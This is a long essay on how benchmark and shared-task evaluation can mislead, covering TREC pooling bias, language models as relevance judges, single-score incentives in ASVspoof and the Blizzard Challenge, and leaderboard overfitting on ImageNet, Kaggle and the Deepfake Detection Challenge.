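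Zobel's main check is now called the leave-out-uniques test. The tester deletes from the key the relevant documents that only one entrant contributed, then scores that entrant again as if it had never taken part. The drop in score estimates how much an outsider would lose by using the collection later. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports an average change of 2.2% for TREC-3 and 0.5% for TREC-5. A stricter version, which leaves out all of a team's runs together, gave 0.8% for TREC-8. A change of assessors can alter scores by as much, so researchers considered these collections safe to reuse. The test raised doubts about some others, such as the 2001 cross-language collection, where the average change was 8.0%.

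However, the test can remove only documents that some team found. If all the entrants use similar methods, they retrieve mostly the same documents, and each team has few unique ones to remove. A collection can therefore pass the test because its entrants were alike, even though similar entrants are the most likely to have missed the same documents.

### Relevant documents without the title words

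That weakness became visible in 2005, when NIST built a collection called AQUAINT from about a million newswire stories. NIST reused 50 topics from an older collection and pooled the first 55 documents from each of 50 runs. It expected a good pool because the runs used many different methods and several involved human searchers.

Most systems began with the words in a topic's title, but one run, from Buckley's company Sabir Research, used the 250 words that occurred most often in the documents already judged relevant to the same topic in the older collection. The run scored only slightly above the median, yet 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant ones that no other run had. Without those 405 in the key, its average precision (a score that is high when a system ranks most of the relevant documents near the top) fell 24%, from 0.266 to 0.202. The best run in the pool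 had the next largest drop, 12%, and no other run lost more than 8%.

Buckley and colleagues traced the anomaly to the title words. The average title word occurred in 72% of the documents judged relevant in AQUAINT, against 59% in the older collection, and the figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics. In the documents that only the Sabir run had found, the average was 53%. They argue that a larger collection contains more documents with the title words. Because systems sensibly rank these documents first, they fill a pool of fixed depth and crowd out relevant documents that use other words. For a topic called "heart attacks", an article that mentions only coronary thrombosis might never reach an assessor.

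The two collections also differ in their documents and assessors, so the comparison is imperfect. But the Sabir run's 405 documents show that relevant documents of the neglected kind existed and that the assessors had not received them from any of the 49 other runs.

Buckley and colleagues suspected the same bias in two collections of 25 million web pages, where about 90% of the relevant documents contained a title word. The leave-out-uniques test gave an average change of only 3.9% for the second collection, not much more than AQUAINT's 3.2%. Most entrants for that collection had searched with title words, so there was no run like Sabir's to expose the problem. The evidence is circumstantial, because a high share of relevant documents with title words does not by itself indicate bias. The share was 85% in the small Web Track collection of 1999, yet when Buckley and colleagues used a Sabir-style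 run to look for missing documents there, they found fewer than one per topic. That search was a better check than leaving out existing entrants, because it added a method the original pool lacked.

An incomplete key can lower an outsider's score but almost never raises it, so a new method that beats the old TREC entrants is almost certainly better. The bias harms methods that seem no better than the old ones, such as a system that matches concepts instead of words. A researcher may drop such a method without learning that the incomplete key had lowered its score.

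### Neural systems on old collections

Systems of that kind became common in the late 2010s, when researchers began to rank documents with neural networks that can match a query to a text that shares few words with it. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) simulated evaluating such systems on an older collection. They built new pools from half of the traditional, mostly word-matching runs in a 2019 TREC track, then compared the resulting ranking of the track's neural runs with the official one.

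Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of systems that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones -1. For document search, tau was 0.68 on the track's main score and -0.12 on a score that depends only on the rank of the first relevant document. With pools built from half of the neural runs, tau was 0.84 on the main score and 0.64 on the other.

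The traditional pools were tiny, though, because they were drawn from only 11 runs, against 27 neural ones, and each run contributed ten documents per topic. Using these pools also ranked other traditional runs less accurately, so some of the error must have come from the pools' size. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that more runs, and more varied ones, might have given better results.

Voorhees and colleagues collected new judgements instead of using simulation. They ran three neural systems and two word-matching ones on TREC-8, added 52 runs from 1999 that NIST had never pooled, and took the top 50 documents from each. Assessors read the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant ones. The ranking of all 134 runs was almost identical under the original and expanded judgements, with a tau above 0.99.

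This is the best evidence that a pooled collection can remain fair to methods invented decades later, but it concerns one of the most expensive collections TREC ever built. The neural systems, trained on other data and not tuned for TREC-8, were also weak. They ranked 52nd, 85th and 96th with the old key. A stronger system might have found more relevant documents missing from that key. Voorhees and colleagues reply that such a system would be scored unfairly only if it found many of them, on many topics, and ranked them above most of the known ones, which they think unlikely. They accept that only judging every document could settle the matter. Their new pool came from search systems too, so anything that both generations of system missed is still unjudged.

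### Why shared errors leave no trace

A further experiment on TREC-8 shows how much a ranking can hide. Thirteen of the runs from 1999 were manual, meaning that people helped produce them, for example by rewording queries or by reading results and searching again. Of the 4,728 known relevant documents, 1,131 came only from these runs. Voorhees and colleagues deleted those documents from the answer key and tried to recover them with pools from the new systems and the remaining automatic runs. They recovered fewer than 100, half of them from a single neural system.

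Without human searchers, the key would have lacked more than a fifth of the known relevant documents. Yet deleting these documents hardly changed the ranking of systems, with a tau of 0.98 on average precision. The automatic runs in the original pools had not ranked them in their first 100 places, so they lost almost nothing. The ranking alone would not have revealed that all those systems had missed the same large set of relevant documents.

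The same thing can happen wherever organisers build the answer key from entrants' output. If all the entrants make the same error, it doesn't lower any of their scores, and a newcomer who avoids it gets no credit.

More entrants help only if their runs miss different relevant documents. Suppose ten runs each miss half of the relevant documents. If they do so independently, the chance that all ten miss a particular document is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand, and the pool of judged documents is nearly complete. But if all ten look for the same words, and a fifth of the relevant documents use other words, the pool will lack that fifth no matter how many similar runs are added.

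Manual searches are valuable because a person can think of other search terms. The best manual run in TREC-8 had an average precision of 0.469, compared with 0.330 for the best automatic run. Organisers can also add manual searches themselves rather than wait for entrants to submit them, as the organisers of NTCIR, another series of search evaluations, did when they built their first collections.

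Varied entrants are not enough if the pool is too shallow for the collection. AQUAINT had varied entrants and its key was still biased, although the variety let Buckley notice the bias. A pool works best when each topic has few relevant documents compared with the number that assessors can read. Voorhees points out in *Building Reusable Test Collections* that organisers don't know how many relevant documents a topic has until they have done much of the judging, and that no one knows how to prove a key unbiased. One of her examples is TREC-COVID, a 2020 competition in searching coronavirus research. When its organisers rescored the first round using judgements from both the first and second rounds, the overall order stayed similar, but at least one of the 143 entries moved 33 places on precision in the first five results.

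### Language models as judges

Human judging is slow. A typical TREC track keeps six contractors busy for two to four weeks, according to Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of searches that match images with text, OpenAI's model o3 labelled 6,554 pairs for about $6. If models judged as well as people, organisers could afford far deeper pools.

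Models agree with people fairly well on single documents, but they are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found that some models agreed with human judges about as well as human judges agree with one another, but that models were more likely to call a passage relevant. According to Soboroff, the mistakes often involved passages that contained words from the query, which resembles the title-word bias in AQUAINT. With one prompt tested in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), the model was too strict. TREC's assessors agreed with 94% of its "relevant" labels but only 68% of its "not relevant" ones. In the image study, o3 missed about a third of the pairs that a human expert accepted.

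The dispute sharpened after TREC's 2024 track on retrieval for AI-written answers. An analysis of the track compared human judgements with those of UMBRELA, a program that prompts a language model to grade passages. The two sets of judgements ranked 75 runs similarly, with a tau of 0.89, and the analysts concluded that automatic judgements could replace human ones. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) object that very weak systems, which any judge can recognise, inflate that figure. Among the best 20 systems tau was 0.51, so the human and automatic rankings disagreed on the order of roughly one pair in four. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since people had judged only 27 queries and two human judges might also disagree about such closely matched systems.

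Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness at the top of the ranking in five earlier years of TREC data, where some runs moved by more than 40 places. Even with equal numbers of topics, between 36% and 72% of the system pairs that were not significantly different under human judgements were significantly different under the model's. But the people and the model had judged different topics, so not all of the disagreement is due to the model.

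### When judge and entrant make the same mistakes

A judge that made random errors would add noise without favouring anyone. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether model judges favour search systems that also use language models. Each system reordered the same 100 passages per query from a word-matching search. For comparison, the researchers sorted the passages by their human labels, which gives the best possible order by human standards, and then made deliberately damaged versions of that order. These are the scores for the 2019 queries:

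| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word-matching search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, which uses a language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorted by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| The same, with first and last results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

With Gemini as the judge, both model-based systems scored higher than the ranking that is ideal according to human labels. Random errors would be very unlikely to produce this result, so the judge and the systems must tend to rate the same passages highly. The experiment can't show whether the human labels or Gemini's are right, because the human labels define the ideal ranking. Balog and colleagues did not find that the judge favoured model-rewritten text, so the bias seems to concern which passages are chosen, not their style.

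Clarke and Dietz simulated the extreme case, in which every entrant uses the judge as part of its system. They reordered all the 2024 runs by UMBRELA's labels. The reordered runs scored better on human judgements, so UMBRELA is a good search tool. But when UMBRELA was also used for scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 on human judgements. Tau among the top 60 systems fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Real entrants would rarely copy the judge so exactly. However, Clarke and Dietz had entered one run designed to exploit a model judge, and it ranked far higher with UMBRELA than with people.

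When an entrant and a judge both take an irrelevant document for a relevant one, the error raises the entrant's score. This does more harm than a gap in the pool, where a relevant document that nobody retrieved goes unnoticed.

Soboroff argues that the problem is one of principle, because deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as searching. A system can't score higher than the answer key it is scored against, so if a model writes the key, a better system's correct disagreements with that model count as mistakes. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) gives his premise some support, finding that programs built to reorder search results judged relevance better than UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of cases.

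### The replies

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) reports a new set of human judgements for the 2019 track that Balog and colleagues used. The overall ranking of systems held up, but some systems did substantially worse, and some already ranked documents as well as people did. Once systems reach that level, scoring against a human key can also count an improvement as an error. This weakens Soboroff's case for any single set of human labels, but it does not make a model an independent judge of systems built on similar models.

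Another reply, that cheap judging solves the original problem with pooling, is only partly right. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) proposes that a model judge every document that any system, old or new, retrieves, so that "no relevant document goes unassessed". The new system in the example above would then get credit for its three extra documents, provided that the model recognised them as relevant. But a relevant document that no system retrieves would still go unjudged, contrary to the quoted claim.

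Better models should also make fewer mistakes, and most of the figures in this dispute come from older, weaker models. But entrants can use newer models too, so what matters is how much the judge's remaining errors overlap with the entrants', which average agreement with people doesn't measure.

Balog and colleagues recommend using models to save assessors' time, not to replace assessors. They describe how Microsoft's search engine Bing has reportedly used model labels since late 2022 and regularly compares them with labels from trained people. Shared-task organisers who adopted this approach would need to check some documents on which the model and the leading entrants agree, because checking only disagreements would miss the errors they share.

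## How a single score directs effort

A shared task can have a sound problem, clean data and a complete answer key and still leave important work undone, because teams have limited time and the score determines which work improves their rank. Economists have studied the same difficulty in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test results. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover, at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

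### Dividing 100 hours between two problems

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and putting more effort into one makes it harder to put effort into the others. If the employer pays only for the task that is easy to measure, the worker abandons the others. One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The client can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. If attention to detail is essential, the client does best to pay a fixed price, with no bonus for punctuality.

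A simpler calculation shows how this could work in a competition. Suppose a team has 100 hours to divide between recognising cloned voices and withstanding adversarial filters. Progress on each problem equals the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours bring the most. If the score gives the two problems weights w₁ and w₂, the team chooses the hours h₁ and h₂ that maximise

w₁√h₁ + w₂√h₂, where h₁ + h₂ = 100.

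The split of hours is best when one more hour would add the same amount to the score on either problem. An extra hour adds about w₁/(2√h₁) on the first problem and w₂/(2√h₂) on the second, and setting these equal gives h₁/h₂ = (w₁/w₂)². If the weights are 9 to 1, the best split is 81 to 1. The second problem then gets only about 1.2 of the 100 hours, although it carries a tenth of the weight, and it would get none if its weight were zero.

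The exact split depends on the square roots. With fourth roots, returns would fall faster, and the same weights would split the hours about 19 to 1. The result that an unweighted problem gets nothing depends on other assumptions: the hours are limited, work on one problem doesn't help with the other, and the team cares only about its score.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider what happens when the last two fail. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, the case for rewarding test results becomes stronger. They also assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some of it without extra pay. In the example, suppose the score leaves out adversarial filters, but the team gives them a weight of 3 because it is curious or has a customer who needs the protection. The weights are then 9 to 3, and the unscored problem gets 10 hours. If a bigger prize doubles the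 value of a good score from 9 to 18, the unscored problem gets fewer than 3 hours.

The 2024 ASVspoof ranking did not reward calibration, and many entries were poorly calibrated. In Wang and colleagues' published results, 15 of the 34 open-condition entries did no better at the threshold fixed in advance than a system that accepts every recording. The problem was not especially hard to reduce. According to *WeDefense* (2026), a standard statistical correction, fitted on the development set, cut one detector's detection cost at the fixed threshold from 0.417 to 0.224 on the test set.

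Some teams calibrated their systems anyway. The third-placed entry in the closed condition had a cost of 0.2976 at the fixed threshold and 0.2975 at its best threshold. The lack of reward may not be the only reason others neglected calibration, since 2024 was the first year the organisers asked for it.

### Putting a price on each kind of error

Choosing a score also means judging which errors do the most harm. Until 2024, ASVspoof's main measure for detectors of online fakes was the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine recordings as often as it accepts fakes. This measure is convenient for comparing systems because it requires no assumptions about how common fakes are or how much damage each error does, but few users would choose that threshold. An accepted fake could do more harm to a bank about to transfer a large sum than to a website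 that checks millions of mostly genuine posts.

The cost that replaced it in 2024 makes those assumptions explicit:

DCF = β·P_miss + P_fa

DCF stands for detection cost function, P_miss is the miss rate (the share of genuine recordings rejected), and P_fa is the false alarm rate (the share of fakes accepted). The organisers assume that 950 of every 1,000 recordings are genuine and 50 are fake, and that accepting a fake does ten times as much harm as rejecting a genuine recording. If rejecting one genuine recording counts as one unit of harm, the total harm is 950·P_miss + 10·50·P_fa. Dividing by 500 gives the formula above, with β = 1.90. The miss rate gets almost twice the weight of the false alarm rate because fakes are assumed to be so rare, even though each accepted fake is ten times as harmful.

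Two invented detectors show how this can change a ranking:

| Detector and threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Genuine rejected, of 950 | Fakes accepted, of 50 | Total harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, equal errors | 10% | 10% | 95 | 5 | 145 | 0.290 |
| A, more lenient | 4% | 26% | 38 | 13 | 168 | 0.336 |
| B, equal errors | 12% | 12% | 114 | 6 | 174 | 0.348 |
| B, more lenient | 4% | 16% | 38 | 8 | 118 | 0.236 |

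Detector A has the better equal error rate, at 10% against 12%. But B's errors do less total harm, because at a lenient threshold it accepts most genuine recordings without accepting many more fakes. If an accepted fake were 100 times as bad as a rejected genuine recording, A's errors would do less harm, with a total of 595 against 714 for B at its better threshold, so neither detector is better for every user.

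The same thing happened in the 2024 closed condition, where an entry with an equal error rate of 20.45% and a cost of 0.478 finished two places above one with a lower error rate (19.10%) but a higher cost (0.534). Such reversals are fairly rare, and one entry came first on both measures.

Researchers still use the older measure, equal error rate, despite the official change. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) reports equal error rates in the main text, because they are widely used, and puts the official costs in an appendix. The model with the lowest official cost was not among the paper's ten best by equal error rate. As recently as November 2026, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* compared commercial detectors by equal error rate on the 2024 data.

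### The Blizzard Challenge and ratings of naturalness

Synthetic speech is harder to score because there are many acceptable ways to say a sentence, so researchers ask people to listen. The Blizzard Challenge, a series of competitions in which teams build synthetic voices from the same recordings, ran its first large listening test in 2005, with six entries. According to King, who has led the series since 2007, that round established the mean opinion score as the standard measure of naturalness. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (2022) explains that listeners hear samples one at a time and rate each, typically from 1 to 5. A system's score is the average of its ratings.

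The organisers also measured intelligibility. For about a decade, systems that joined pieces of recorded speech tended to sound the most natural, while systems that generated speech from a statistical model tended to be easier to understand. A blind person choosing a screen reader might well have preferred the second kind, which would have ranked lower on naturalness alone.

By 2021 the best systems had nearly reached the top of the scale. *DelightfulTTS* (2021) describes Microsoft's entry that year, which listeners rated significantly more natural than any other entry and not significantly different from the human speaker. The entry and the speaker may still have sounded different, but the test could register little further improvement. By the 2023 round, King writes, a consensus was emerging that mean opinion scores and similar standard methods were "no longer fit for purpose".

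The rating method had problems besides this ceiling. Listeners usually hear isolated sentences, so their ratings are a poor guide to how a voice would sound in a conversation or a long story. Ratings also depend on the other systems in the test, so a voice that gets 4.0 among poor competitors might get 3.5 among excellent ones. Researchers often compare scores from different tests even though this makes them incomparable. King's example is VALL-E 2, a voice-cloning system whose makers used scores from many separate listening tests to claim that it matched human speech.

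Meanwhile, many research systems had become worse at basic parts of reading text aloud, such as working out that "£1.99" means "one pound ninety-nine" and whether "bass" is a fish or a musical term. King reports that many recent systems handle such text crudely and make "silly errors" that older systems avoided. A naturalness test reveals these errors only if its sentences happen to contain the difficult cases, and he expects newer tests with carefully chosen sentences to catch them.

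Some companies with mature commercial products have kept a separate step that works out pronunciation, and King notes that being able to correct mispronunciations is critical for most commercial uses. The effort model predicts this contrast when outside customers care about something that barely affects the score. Researchers also dropped the older methods because they hoped that large models would learn pronunciation from data.

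King's criticism of the ratings carries some weight because his own competition made them standard, although he also co-wrote a study promoting an alternative. The alternative is based on MUSHRA, a method from audio engineering, and has listeners compare several systems directly. He thinks the field ultimately needs a set of tests suited to different uses. Reviewers may have helped keep the old measure in place. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) reminds them that a paper should not necessarily lose marks for omitting a basic mean opinion score test, which suggests that some reviewers had been demanding one.

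### What an average hides

Most benchmark scores are averages too. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the usual score as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the system, n is the number of test items, f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to item i, yᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ measures how wrong the system was. If the items are a large random sample and the system's makers have not used them, the score is a good estimate of the average error on new items of the same kind. It does not show whether the errors are scattered or concentrated, and an attacker does not choose items at random.

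Two systems can both be right 97% of the time but fail in different ways. One might fail at random on 3% of its attempts, while the other always fails on the same 3% of questions. If each has to answer a question correctly four times in a row, the first succeeds on about 89% of questions (0.97 to the fourth power) and the second on 97%. Someone who needs a long series of correct answers has reason to worry about the first system, which would get through 100 different questions without an error only about 5% of the time. The second would be more dangerous as a security system, because an attacker who found one of its weak points could exploit it repeatedly.

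*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published by Google researchers in November, measures how consistently 18 AI models answer 544 questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they succeeded at least once on every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average score fell to 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

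The gap was far larger for weaker models. The least consistent of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded at least once on nearly every family, but its consistency score was only 18.6%. The overall average also doesn't show that 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. Failures are therefore more common in these figures than in a random sample of easy questions, and the figures do not show how often models fail in everyday use. This selection does not undermine the main finding that models with nearly perfect averages can be noticeably less dependable when they have to be right every time.

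*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google also opened a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks on which leading models still fail. In the effort model, the contest gives weight to problems that had none in the benchmark's original score.

### Why organisers still choose one score

A competition may not settle much if it has several scores and no agreement on which matters most. The 2024 ASVspoof organisers published four measures for each detector: the cost at the best threshold, the cost at the fixed threshold, the equal error rate, and a further measure sensitive to calibration. In both the closed and the open condition, one entry was best on two measures and another was best on the other two. Both teams could have claimed victory if the organisers had not made the first measure the official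 one.

Naming the measure in advance also makes it harder to report results selectively. Suppose a worthless change to a system has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement on any one measure. A researcher who tries ten unrelated measures has about a 40% chance of finding an apparent improvement on at least one. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but researchers would still be tempted to report only the measures that improved.

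Funders want a clear result so they can tell whether a field is making progress. In 1966 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work DARPA supported, assigned a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in one summer. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite this as an example of the promises that later left DARPA staff unsure whether the field had made any progress. Public scores on withheld data gave the staff a way to check for progress.

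A single score can still reward more than one kind of work. The AI Cyber Challenge, for example, gave points for both finding and repairing flaws. But the organisers must decide in advance how much each kind of work counts, and a problem nobody has thought of gets no weight. Publishing other measures alongside the official one can show some of what it neglects, as the 2024 costs at a fixed threshold showed the neglect of calibration.

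## What years of testing on the same data do and do not distort

A team that keeps submitting, and keeps whatever raises its score, can climb a leaderboard without improving its system, because each score reveals information about the test set. This is called adaptive overfitting. Researchers found very little of it when they checked ImageNet and Kaggle, although machine learning textbooks have long warned against it. Scores fell much further when the test data changed in kind. Language models have since introduced a different problem, because their training data may contain the test itself.

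### A high score from random answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly a leaderboard could mislead in principle. Suppose an entrant submits 900 sheets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes/no questions. By chance, a typical sheet gets about 40 more or fewer than 5,000 right. The entrant keeps every sheet that scored above 5,000 and flips all the answers on the others, so a sheet with 4,960 right becomes one with 5,040 right. The sheets now average about 50.4% correct.

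Next, the entrant takes a majority vote of the 900 sheets on each question. On a typical question, 453.6 votes are right, and chance moves that number by about 15 in either direction. The right answer therefore starts with a lead of 3.6 votes, or 0.24 standard deviations, which is enough to win the vote on nearly 60% of the questions. For *k* sheets and *n* questions, with *k* much smaller than *n*, the result is

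apparent accuracy ≈ 0.5 + 0.32√(k/n).

The 0.32 is 0.8 times 0.4, because the lead is 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations and, near the middle of a bell curve, each standard deviation adds about 0.4 to the probability of winning. On new questions the entrant would still get 50%, having learned only about chance results on this test. Blum and Hardt's version discards the losing sheets instead of flipping them, which by the same reasoning gives about 57%.

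They simulated the attack on a leaderboard that worked like Kaggle's, with 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The entrant did not need to know which 4,000. The final vote scored well above chance on the 4,000 public questions and about 50% on the other 8,000.

Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a team's score can improve at most about 100 times, however often the team submits. The attack fails because only about seven of 900 random sheets would set a record, and a vote among so few gains little. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number.

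Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, and the differences were not statistically significant. So the Ladder seems to do little harm, but this test couldn't show that a real competition needs it, because there was little overfitting to prevent.

The protection also has limits. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder needs test data in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets entrants overfit severely when the test set is small.

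### ImageNet rebuilt

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set to find out how much of the progress was real. They took 10,000 pictures from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Then they tested published models on both sets, allowing one guess per picture:

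| Model | Original pictures | New pictures | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

When Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on newly collected pictures, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. They divide such a drop into three possible sources: adaptive overfitting to the old pictures through repeated testing, differences between the old and new pictures, and chance in which new pictures were drawn. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point either way.

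The newest models lost the least accuracy, but they should have lost the most if overfitting explained the rest of the drop, since they came after the most tuning. Each extra point on the original pictures came with roughly 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures rebuilt in the same way, the gain was roughly 1.7 points.

They therefore blame a difference between the pictures, and suspect the labelling. For each candidate picture, they recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object. When they chose only the pictures with the highest agreement, models scored about 2 points better than on the original test. When they matched the agreement rates of the original pictures, models scored about 12 points worse. All these pictures came from the same pool and had correct labels.

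*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) offers an explanation for why the new test was harder even though the agreement rates had been matched. Only a limited number of workers judged each picture, so the measured rate depended partly on luck. The raw candidates from Flickr matched their labels less well, on average, than pictures that had already passed ImageNet's selection. A high measured rate was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new picture, and the new set was harder than its measured rates suggested. Repeated testing plays no part in either explanation of the drop.

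Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting in which years of reuse raised every model's score by the same amount, because this would leave the ranking unchanged. The rebuilt test is therefore good evidence that the higher-ranked models were better, but weaker evidence of how good any of them was.

### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the main difficulty with the ImageNet study because they usually split the test set at random into a public part, used for the leaderboard, and a private part, used for the final ranking. A random split gives both parts the same kind of data, so any systematic gap between a team's scores on them should come from adapting to the public part.

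*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The two scores agreed closely. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, where overfitting is most likely, they typically differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Most of the exceptions have a likely cause in how the organisers made the test set. In a competition on brain recordings from seven people, the organisers split the test set by person, so the public and private parts differed in kind. A competition on the sentiment of reviews had only 500 test items, 100 of them private.

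The study did not cover competitions in which entrants predict a quantity, such as a price. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit. Roelofs and colleagues question whether such limits make results more reliable, but data from competitions with limits can't show what would happen without them.

Small effects on scores can still matter to competitors. In a 2014 Kaggle competition on Higgs boson data, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), it had adjusted its system semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, uses the private rankings because its makers found that submissions sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard.

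However, when many teams have nearly equal scores, chance alone can move them many places, so a change of rank does not prove overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead for this reason. The same caution applies to *MS MARCO* (2021), which checked a leaderboard for document search. On 45 additional queries, the leader on the public test of 5,793 queries came third or fourth on average, but a sample of 45 leaves a lot of room for chance.

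### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may protect themselves without meaning to. If they respond only to clear improvements on the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder.

Another reason is that real entries vary much less than random answer sheets. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers tend to make the same predictions, so a thousand of them amount to far fewer separate attempts. A test with many categories is also much harder to overfit than a yes/no test, according to research cited in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), and ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

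Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, directly measured the effect of tuning on the test set by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. They picked the best combination twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test set, a method that textbooks forbid.

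On CIFAR-10, picking settings by test score raised the reported accuracy of the eight designs tested by between 0.08 and 0.18 points. In nearly half the runs, both methods led to the same settings. On MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the gain was between 1.0 and 1.6 points. The ranking of designs stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places.

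Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. That advice holds only if everyone tunes on the test set. On MRPC, several neighbouring designs were less than half a point apart, so a researcher who tuned on the test set could easily overtake one who had not. The experiment also examined only one random search at a time. Overfitting may be worse when a person learns from each result, or when hundreds of research groups reuse a test for years.

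Leaderboards for language models may be easier to exploit because many report several scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the Ladder's kind of protection weakens as the number of scores grows. Few entries set a record when there is only one score, but when there are ten, an entry can set a record for some mix of them, so many more entries reveal information about the test.

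Researchers tried a version of the random-answer attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each entry sent every question to one of two existing models at random, and the final entry followed the majority of the entries that had looked promising. The researchers counted a false win when the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on questions they had held back. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, false wins occurred in 48.5% of trials on average. When it showed the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the average was 95.2%.

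These attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than an honest developer would make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem, but their result is good reason not to assume that Kaggle's record with single scores carries over.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test was probably a case of distribution shift, where new data differ in kind from the data used to build and test a system. Recht and colleagues had tried to avoid such a difference, but Meta (then Facebook) created one on purpose in its Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ran on Kaggle from December 2019 to March 2020. Entrants competed for $1 million to build programs that detect videos in which software has swapped one person's face for another's. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020),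 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models.

In the DeepFake Detection Challenge, the public leaderboard used 4,000 clips that Meta had made with paid actors, and the final ranking used 10,000 hidden clips. Half of the hidden clips were of the same kind, with new actors, and half were real and fake videos found on the internet (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*).

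The best model on the public clips was right on 82.56% of them. The official winner, Selim Seferbekov's model, was right on 65.18% of the hidden clips and had ranked fourth on the public ones. The other four prizewinners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. The two accuracy figures come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't show how much any one model's accuracy fell.

Dolhansky and colleagues report the winners' log loss separately for the two halves of the hidden set. Log loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Lower scores are better, and a program that rated every clip 50% likely to be fake would score about 0.69.

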